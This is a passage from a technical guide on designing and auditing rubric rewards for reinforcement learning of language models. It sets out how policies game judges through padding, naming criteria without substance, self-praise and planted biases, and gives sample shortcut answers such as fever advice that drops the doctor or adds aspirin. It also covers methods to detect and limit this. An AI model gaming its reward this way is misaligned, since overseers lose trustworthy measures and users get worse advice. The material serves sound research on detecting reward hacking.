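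If weights of 4 and 6 give similar results but 0 gives worse ones, the criterion helps but its exact weight makes little difference, so the developer can keep the weight that experts find easiest to defend. If all four settings give similar results, the pass rates will show whether the policy always meets the criterion or hardly ever does. If 4 and 6 produce clearly different policies, the developer should show experts answers from both and let them choose, because the weight then determines which kind of advice the model gives.

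## Looking for shortcuts the reward pays for before training

Retraining a model at several weights takes days. A developer can find many bad incentives much faster by examining the reward itself.

In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the reward however hard it is to meet. Suppose again that the policy tells the parent to seek care in 2% of its responses and meets each of the other criteria half the time. Raising the pass rates of C3, C4 and C5 (fluids, thermometer and reassurance) from 50% to 100% would add 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, to the average reward. To gain as much from C1, the policy would have to raise its pass rate from 2% to 32%. It can make the first change by adding three stock sentences it can already write, but the second may require it to learn which symptoms need a doctor at which ages.

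*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses this argument to explain why its medical model got worse, but notes that the argument is about the objective and does not prove what training will do. Once a policy always meets the minor criteria, it can raise the reward further only by meeting C1. Easy criteria therefore do lasting harm only if something is limited. A language model doesn't get tired, but training has a limited number of steps, answers have a maximum length, and a small model may be unable to meet a hard criterion at all. With 30 criteria per prompt, the policy also nearly always has another easy one left to meet.

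### What economists know about rewarding several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure well. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the tests.

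In their model, the worker chooses an amount of effort for each task, written together as *t*. The employer sees only noisy measures of the results, with average values μ(*t*), and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α on each measure. The worker picks the *t* that maximizes α<sup>⊤</sup>μ(*t*) − *C*(*t*), where *C* is the personal cost of the effort. Knowing this, the employer chooses the bonus rates that maximize

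$$B(t)-C(t)-\tfrac{r}{2}\,\alpha^{\top}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

Here *B* is the benefit of the work, and the last term is the cost of exposing a cautious worker to random variation in pay. This cost grows with the worker's dislike of risk, *r*, and with the noise in the measures, **Σ**.

If a worker minds only the total effort, not how it is divided among tasks, a bigger bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. The best contract can then be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure some of the work well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's attention.

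A developer can't weaken the incentive by making every weight smaller, because GRPO's scaling cancels any common factor. A stronger KL penalty or a shorter run weakens it, but the policy then learns less from the rubric, as the medical experiments showed. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, but that helps little when one model has to write the whole answer.

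### When no weights can encourage the right effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which kinds of effort a scoring rule can encourage. In their main example, a student divides a fixed amount of time between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework from the internet. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks.

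Suppose an hour of studying contributes *a<sub>T</sub>* to the test and *a<sub>W</sub>* to the homework, an hour of cheating contributes *c<sub>T</sub>* to the test, and an hour of copying contributes *c<sub>W</sub>* to the homework. The student can replace an hour of study with *a<sub>T</sub>*/*c<sub>T</sub>* hours of cheating and *a<sub>W</sub>*/*c<sub>W</sub>* hours of copying and get the same marks. This saves time if

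$$\frac{a_T}{c_T}+\frac{a_W}{c_W}<1$$

The student can use the time saved to raise the marks further, so no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will make studying worthwhile. If the sum is 1 or more, some weights will get the student to spend all the time studying.

For example, suppose studying contributes 2 to each of two marks and each shortcut contributes 3 to one mark. The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so suitable weights exist, even though a shortcut is the fastest way to raise either mark alone. If marks rise in proportion to effort, any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 on the test works. With equal weights, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating on the test adds 1.5. With 80% of the weight on the test, studying still adds 2 but cheating adds 2.4. If studying contributed only 1 to each mark, no weights would work.

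Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this to any number of activities and marks. Let α<sub>*ki*</sub> be the amount that a unit of activity *k* contributes to mark *i*. The least effort that can replace one unit of activity *j* without lowering any mark is

$$\kappa_j=\min_{y\ge 0}\ \sum_k y_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\,y_k\ \ge\ \alpha_{ji}\ \text{ for every } i$$

If κ<sub>*j*</sub> is below 1, nobody trying to maximize the score will put any effort into activity *j*. If κ<sub>*j*</sub> equals 1, putting all one's effort into *j* is optimal under some weighted sum. They also prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can encourage a given mix of activities, a weighted sum can too.

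This is consistent with the case for gates, since a gate on C1 and a weight above 5 on C1 both put response A ahead of B. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but finding them requires knowing how much each activity contributes to each mark. It also assumes that marks rise smoothly with effort, unlike yes-or-no verdicts, and that no activity lowers a mark, which rules out criteria such as brevity.

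The negative result is more useful for rubrics. Suppose the judge accepts "watch for any warning signs" as a list of warning signs, and that vague sentence is easier to produce than a real list. Changing the weights or adding a gate won't help, because the judge accepts both. The developer has to change the criterion or the judge.

### How people have gamed scores

Some people falsify the data used to evaluate them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. The nearest counterpart in training is a response that gets credit for something it doesn't contain.

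Other shortcuts shift real effort to whatever is scored. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want three of these, in which teachers work harder, work more effectively or teach more. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. When teachers reallocate time to the tested material, the scores are genuine, but untested subjects may suffer. Similarly, a policy in training that adds facts to meet more criteria really does meet them, even if the answer becomes harder to use.

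A third approach is to pressure the people who make the index. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. According to the Press Herald, the investigators, from the law firm WilmerHale, concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressured staff to change China's data.

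According to press coverage quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, the first attempts to raise China from 85th place included adding data for Hong Kong. When these failed, staff modified the indicators for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" of the investigation. The World Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* in September 2021.

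A policy normally can't change its own rubric, so the closest counterpart to this pressure is a developer who picks a judge or rewrites a criterion because the scores look better afterwards. A milder risk is that criteria revised using the policy's own responses may drift towards what the policy already does. *MetaRubric* revises its criteria this way, but accepts a new wording only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged.

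### Editing answers and watching the reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a test that can reveal reallocation before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that imitate a gaming policy, and scored them again. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, under four combining rules:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric | One overall rating |
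|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Harmless rewording moved the reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item was worth about as much as meeting two average criteria in a rubric of 30. An answer that dropped the key advice and named one extra item would score about six points higher. The needless test did not lower the reward because no criterion forbade it, but ProRubric's failure clauses penalized it.

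None of the four rules lowered the score much when the key advice was removed, possibly because many of the original answers had already failed the relevant criterion or group and had no credit to lose. A developer who repeats the test should report the effect of this edit separately for answers that met the criterion beforehand.

The results also varied by field. Here the researchers added a second edit, which inserted correct and relevant material that no criterion had requested. They also checked how often the edited answers still met a separate criterion against repetition and unhelpful material:

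| Field | Reward for naming an item | Naming edits with no effect on the reward | Reward for unrequested material | Change in answers free of padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | 37 of 300 | +22.7 | −25.0 points |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | 66 of 300 | +17.9 | −33.6 points |
| Writing | +1.3 | 71 of 300 | +18.9 | −37.5 points |
| Science | −0.8 | 195 of 300 | +10.8 | −31.9 points |

The rewards are weighted sums, and the last column covers the unrequested material. That material presumably earned credit because it overlapped with existing criteria or the judge was lenient. Putting it inside the answer instead of at the end made little difference. In science, naming an item usually had no effect because the criteria tend to require a derivation or a specific result.

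The test only partly predicted the results of training. Naming items raised the reward most in medicine, which later deteriorated most. But science deteriorated more than dialogue, although naming items did not raise the reward in science, and writing improved even though padding raised the reward almost as much as it did in medicine. The test shows which shortcuts raise the reward, but not whether the policy will learn them or how much harm they will do.

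The same edits can show which flaws a proposed remedy detects. The researchers tried adding a general criterion about scope, which failed 54% of the original answers and 82% of those with extra rubric terms. It failed 57% of answers missing their key sentence, about the same as for harmless paraphrases. The criterion therefore discouraged padding but did little to discourage omitting the key advice.

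For the invented fever rubric, the test needs only a few edits:

| Edit | Reward before | Reward after | Likely effect on the baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a line about fluids to A | 0.5 | 0.6 | little |
| Remove the doctor from the complete response | 1.0 | 0.5 | serious harm |
| Remove the doctor from A and add everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | serious harm |
| Add a recommendation of aspirin to the complete response | 1.0 | 1.0 | possible serious harm |

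The last two edits are the worrying ones because they make the advice dangerous without lowering the reward. The third edit turns A into B, and testing only the removal of the doctor would have missed this.

Judging the original and six edits for each of 300 cases means judging 2,100 responses, less than 2% of the number in one of the paper's training runs. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of naming an item in medicine was 5.9 to 8.7, or about ±1.4 points. With 75 cases it would be about ±2.8 points, which is narrow enough to detect the effect in medicine but not the one in dialogue.

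### Credit that survives when the evidence is gone

The edit test can also show whether the judge gives credit for content the response lacks. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit.

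To measure it, they took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 edited each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything needed to meet a particular criterion but kept the generic statements. The other deleted generic statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit for the criterion:

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
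|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some of the original responses may have lacked the required content, leaving nothing to delete, but the judge was still wrong to credit them. However, the test included only responses the judge had already credited, so it overstates how often the judge would credit an arbitrary response that lacks the content.

Such errors shrink a criterion's reward gain. If the rates in the table applied to all responses, the gain would be the difference between the two columns, which is only 0.11 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.25 for GPT-5.4-mini. The weight of 5 on C1 would then act like a weight of about 0.6 or 1.3, respectively.

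A single grading error can also reverse an update. In the group of four responses to the parent, A and B both have an advantage of −0.17. Suppose B also includes the remark that "doctors see many babies with fevers", and the judge counts this as advice to seek care. B's reward rises to 1.0 and its advantage to +0.95, while A's advantage falls to −0.51. GRPO would then reinforce B, even though it never advises the parent to take the baby to a doctor.

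*MetaRubric* tries to prevent this by asking the judge for three scores from 0 to 1 on each criterion. They measure whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion gets the lowest of the three:

$$\rho_k=\min\left(u_k^{\text{sat}},\,u_k^{\text{cov}},\,u_k^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

A vague answer should fail on coverage, while a specific but wrong figure passes on coverage and fails on satisfaction. The method also caps the total reward according to how well the evidence supports the whole response, and reduces it for padding or irrelevance. On most tasks, a small model that sees only the response answers multiple-choice questions about the facts the response should contain. This check doesn't depend on the judge.

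Each training prompt also has a second version with one relevant fact changed. The fever prompt's second version might be about a healthy two-year-old, for whom a fever alone is usually less urgent. Each version has its own rubric, so a stock answer shouldn't score well on both.

Removing the evidence checks lowered accuracy on the hard version of HealthBench by 1.2 points and the score on a dental X-ray benchmark by 2.6. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points across three models. Other training algorithms without these changes came much closer, with the best trailing by 0.2 to 1.8 points, or one to nine answers on a test of 500 questions. Each result comes from a single run.

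The revised rubric also did not help on its own. A fresh model that Fan and Yoon trained on the final version scored 9.0 on the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest that the revisions suited the errors the policy was making at the time. A developer who revises a rubric before training should therefore test whether the new version trains a better model.

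### Attacking the rubric

Edits can reveal only the shortcuts the developer thinks of. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for others. Its method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the prompt, then alternates between attacking and repairing the rubric.

In the attack step, a model sees the rubric, writes a response that should meet every criterion while failing the task in some important way, and describes the defect. The attack succeeds if the usual judge gives the response full marks and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious. In one example, the response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error the original rubric didn't check for.

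In the repair step, another model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the new criteria detect the defect without damaging the valid ones. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They also tried leaving out parts of the attack:

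| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible defects but writes no response | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes a response but doesn't try to include a defect | 72.8% |
| Best competing method (*Chasing the Tail*) | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Writing out a flawed response lets the judge check whether the rubric misses the defect. When the attacker only described possible defects, some repairs probably penalized good responses. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the gain didn't come from much longer rubrics.

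The researchers then trained three small models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 user prompts. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. For the smallest model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.3% with RubricArmor and 22.8% with the best competing method. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 42.4% and 42.2%. On the hard HealthBench questions, RubricArmor also had the highest communication score for all three models, whereas some competing rubrics lowered it. These results are useful evidence against padding, although the benchmarks used a language model as judge.

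The method needs many model calls for each prompt, and any mistake by the second judge can end up in the rubric. More fundamentally, an attack succeeds only if the response meets every criterion. On the fever rubric, the attacker could find the complete response that also recommends aspirin, but never B, which fails C1. RubricArmor can therefore find missing or vague criteria, but not major criteria whose weight is too low. The experiments also gave every criterion equal weight.

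*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines a successful attack more broadly, as any case where a dishonest answer scores at least as high as an honest one. If "harmful" replaces "dishonest" in this definition, B would count as a successful attack on the fever rubric because it ties with A.

The tasks ask for conclusions that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence includes no prevention trials and gives no such figure. A generated rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0% on prevention, an apparent confusion of a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect. An attacker that gave this answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

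Across 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. Giving the rubric writer safety instructions did not solve the problem. On 45 especially difficult tasks, no attack succeeded against rubrics based on a written list of what an honest answer may and may not claim. These tasks are deliberately unanswerable, so the rates don't apply directly to ordinary medical or writing prompts.

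The rates also depend heavily on which model setup checks whether an attack is dishonest. Qin and colleagues changed only this checker, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, and found success rates of 33%, 76% and 67% with three different checkers. The second and third checkers also flagged all 15 attacks that the first flagged, so the three disagreed only about the remaining cases.

A developer who compares rubrics by attacking them should therefore use the same attacker and checker throughout, and have a person read a sample of the attacks, including some that the checker rejected. A low success rate can mean that the rubric is sound, the attacker is weak or the checker is lenient. Adding a few known shortcuts, such as B and the aspirin answer, helps distinguish these cases, because a checker that passes them is too lenient.

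## Detecting and limiting gaming during training

Checks before training can't find every shortcut, because the policy tries far more responses than any developer or attacker will. A successful shortcut raises the reward, so the reward won't reveal the ones those checks miss. *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to the hard HealthBench questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

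A constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might still change as the policy changes, so the researchers also compared the verdicts criterion by criterion. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini accepted a criterion that the stronger judge rejected.

### What to log

Each of the usual signals can reveal some kinds of gaming and miss others:

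| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the training judge | whether the policy is still changing in the rewarded direction | gaming of any kind |
| Stronger judges on the same criteria | credit that the training judge gives wrongly | faults that no criterion covers |
| Held-out criteria | harm to qualities that someone wrote down | harm to anything else |
| Judges without a rubric | padding, errors and other omitted faults | faults that their instructions play down |
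| Scores by dimension | a quality that falls while the total rises, as communication style did for Xia and colleagues | qualities without criteria |
| Answer length, and the share of answers at the maximum length | padding and templates | the difference between padding and useful detail |

The first and last two cost almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so a developer can afford to run such a judge only periodically, on a sample of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 test prompts every 25 steps. If the developer saves the answers as well as the scores, they can later regrade the answers with a different judge or rubric.

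### How much of the new credit is wrong

To see what training was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that had just started to earn credit, and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of their three-model panel. Let *N<sub>ik</sub>* be 1 if the training judge credits criterion *k* on prompt *i* now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Let *J<sub>ik</sub>* be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then

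$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

Suppose the judge gives an answer to the feverish baby's parent new credit for C1 (seek care now) and C5 (reassurance), and the whole panel rejects the credit for C1. C1 has five times the weight of C5, so the exploitation rate for that answer is 5/6.

| Field | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
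|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of gaming than its level, because judges make errors even without gaming. On the untrained model's medical answers, 10.3% of verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, gave credit wrongly and 6.8% withheld it wrongly, taking the panel's majority as correct. If those answers met about 30% of the criteria, about 31% of the weak judge's credits were wrong before training. The same calculation gives 15% for the strong judge, so its exploitation rate in medicine is close to what its ordinary errors would produce.

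HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge, show the same pattern. When trained with the weak judge, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When trained with the strong judge, it kept almost all of its gain. The exploitation rate with the weak judge rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

Overall ratings from judges without a rubric also fell less with a stronger judge. In medicine, they fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge, more than twice the drop with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge, about five times the drop with the strong one. The remaining decline with the strong judge is consistent with the lack of penalties for faults in these rubrics.

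### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe and sort all 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit that the panel unanimously rejected. The examples here apply their categories to the fever rubric:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for warning signs and what to do about them, and the answer gives only the signs. |
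| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The answer calls fever in young babies serious, and the judge infers advice to see a doctor. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks how to take a temperature, and the answer only mentions thermometers. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A better judge therefore reduces the number of errors without removing any one kind.

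In the largest group, a third of all cases, the criterion requires two things and the answer supplies only one. A developer can fix many of these without paying for a better judge by splitting the criterion in two and dividing its weight between the parts.

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it. If ℓ(*o* | ·) is the average log-probability per token of answer *o*, *x* is the prompt and *C* is the rubric, the self-internalization gap is

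$$\Delta=\operatorname{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns these answers a higher probability when it is given the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric.

The comparison works because the policy follows a rubric well when given one. In medicine, the panel judged that the untrained model met criteria carrying 75% of the weight when it was given the rubric, far more than any trained version met without it.

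In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so where they peak is more informative. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. In the weak-judge medical runs across three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward compared with the best checkpoint, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%. These differences are small, but the method needs no judge.

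The gap shows when the policy has stopped learning the rubric, but it can't detect what the rubric omits, so it can't show whether the rubric is worth learning. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept improving throughout, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, so it is hard to test a method for detecting it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature:

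$$r_{\text{biased}}=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

The features were particular words (lexical bias), blessing phrases (tone), praise of the answer itself, and a specific format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction following and on medical questions, and recorded the clean score separately. They took gaming to start at the first step where the biased score was well above the clean one and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. Both thresholds are a matter of choice, so they tried 12 pairs and used the most frequent result.

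Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that answers with the feature were more likely to do well on the real task than answers without it.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began | Best detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medicine | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
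| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instruction following | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Within each task, gaming began earlier when the feature was more common in good answers. This is another case of credit by association. Training on the real task makes the feature more frequent, so the policy receives the bonus more often. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

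Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly. The share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. The model had trouble producing that format. Even when asked directly, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A developer who checks every 100 steps could therefore miss most of the change, but checking every 20 or 25 steps would show it developing.

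The amount of harm depended on the bias. Unbiased training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The model with the lexical bias reached 44.4, but the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. Some of the gaming models scored about the same as the untrained model on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, so a stable score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that a model isn't gaming its reward.

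To detect gaming, Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log. The agent gets the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears and then narrows down when it began. With the better underlying model, its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average, and most of the error came from the format run. General coding agents based on Claude models were off by 45 to 70 steps. Monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six cases, and showing them the scores didn't help.

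The agent benefits from comparing checkpoints, because a single answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless. However, a developer watching a live run doesn't yet have answers from late in training. All six runs in this comparison contained gaming, and each had only one planted bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in ordinary training.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

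*Rubric Dropout* proposes a way to reduce the reward a model gets from shortcuts. At each training step, the method removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from those that remain. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls and the developer can log the full reward.

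The researchers show that if each criterion has a chance *f* of removal, the average unscaled advantage shrinks by the same factor for every response. What changes is its variance, which for response *i* is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,(s_{ki}-\bar s_k)^2$$

Here *s̄<sub>k</sub>* is the group's average verdict on criterion *k*. A response gets a noisier signal when its lead comes from one heavily weighted criterion than when it comes from many lightly weighted ones. The paper offers this as an intuition for why the method works, not a proven mechanism.

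The table shows the stronger judge's score, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Model | Field | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

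Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further at every size, while removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none.

Dropout slowed the decline more than it improved the best result. In medicine, the 8B model's score peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with 50% dropout. In science, its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. A developer who can identify the peak and stop there gets most of the benefit, so dropout is most useful as protection against training too long when a stronger judge is too expensive to run often.

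Dropout is risky for a criterion that should outweigh all the others. With five criteria, a 50% setting removes two and keeps three, so C1 is included on 60% of steps. On the other 40%, response B, which never mentions a doctor, scores higher than response A, which does only that. Suppose half the group resembles A, half resembles B, and C1 has a weight of 10. Without dropout, A's advantage is +1 on every step. With dropout, it is +1 on 60% of steps and −1 on 40%, which averages +0.2. The result that dropout only rescales the average holds before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but not afterwards. A developer should therefore exempt such a criterion from dropout.

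### Shifting weight to what the policy can learn

Tyagi and colleagues go the other way and concentrate the reward. When they sampled answers from two untrained models, 17% to 26% of criteria were ones that every response in the group met, and another 20% to 33% were ones that none met. About half the stated weight therefore taught the policy nothing. Their method, POW3R, moves some of that weight to criteria that currently separate the responses. Let *v<sub>j</sub>* be the variance of the verdicts on criterion *j*, and let *g<sub>j</sub>* be the square root of *v<sub>j</sub>* plus a tiny constant. The method multiplies the criterion's weight by

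$$\alpha_j=\text{clip}_{[0.67,\,1.5]}\left(0.5+0.5\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g}\right)$$

where *ḡ* is the weighted average of *g* among criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style. The factors move gradually, once per pass over the data, and each category keeps an equal share of the total.

On hard HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B scored 29.6 with the ordinary weighted sum, 30.5 with equal category shares and 32.7 with POW3R. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 29.9, 30.7 and 31.5. Part of the gain over the weighted sum therefore came from balancing the categories. In one image-question run, POW3R reached 46% at step 83, and the weighted sum reached it at step 249. The evaluations were 83 steps apart, so the speed-up is approximate.

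Independent tests of POW3R have had mixed results. It scored about 0.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO in Yazdani and colleagues' results, and *RAR²* found it 1.5 to 1.8 points higher. But in the tests for *Rubric Dropout*, POW3R averaged 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary reward, and POW3R's judge gave more unearned credit.

These results may be compatible, because the method probably speeds up learning, including the learning of shortcuts. POW3R's best checkpoint in the unfavourable test scored 31.0, almost level with the ordinary reward's 31.2, so its disadvantage appeared only later. That test used a weak training judge and a stronger final one, whereas *RAR²* used the same judge for both. Tyagi and colleagues also trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, which is strong for this kind of work and may have prevented late gaming.

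The method can also lower the weight of a criterion before any response meets it. Suppose all five criteria in the fever rubric are in one category, no response mentions a doctor (C1), and half the responses meet each of the other criteria. If this continues, the factor for C1 falls to 0.67 and the other factors rise to about 1.48, which cuts C1's share of the weight from 50% to 31%. If the policy then writes response A for the first time, A scores 0.31 and loses to B, which scores 0.69. Putting C1 in its own category prevents this, because the method moves weight only within categories.

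### Removing criteria with unreliable verdicts

Verdicts can also vary because the judge is inconsistent, and a method that follows variance will reward that noise. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, have the judge rule on every response five times. Let φ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. The share of the variance in the average of *K* verdicts that reflects lasting differences between responses is

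$$\rho_K=\frac{K\varphi}{1+(K-1)\varphi}$$

In the earlier example, 40% of the variance for C2 (warning signs) was noise, so φ is 0.6 and a single verdict is 60% reliable. The average of five verdicts is 88% reliable.

The method estimates φ for each criterion in each group. It removes a criterion from that group's reward if the probability that ρ<sub>*K*</sub> ≥ 0.5 is below 0.55, except that it always keeps criteria with weights of 8 or more and criteria with too little evidence.

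Across five test sets in medicine, law, finance and other professional work, the average score of Qwen3-4B rose from 30.6 with the ordinary reward to 33.7. For a 30B model, it rose from 43.9 to 47.5. The same judge was used in training and in these tests, but experts who compared answers without knowing their source also favored the new 4B model. They preferred it in 72 of 100 medical pairs and the old one in nine. In law and finance, the counts were 79 and 18.

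The HealthBench score depended a good deal on the threshold. It was 46.2 without any removal, 46.7 at a threshold of 0.40, 49.7 at 0.55 and 44.6 at 0.70. Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered it to 43.1. This random choice was fixed for each prompt, so the removed criteria always had a weight of zero. *Rubric Dropout* also removes criteria at random, but it draws a new set at every step, so each criterion counts some of the time.

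Yin and colleagues report that the method adds less than 3% to training time, but their baseline also used five verdicts per criterion. A developer who now collects one verdict per criterion would need five times as many. The judge ran on 16 GPUs, twice as many as the 4B policy needed for training.

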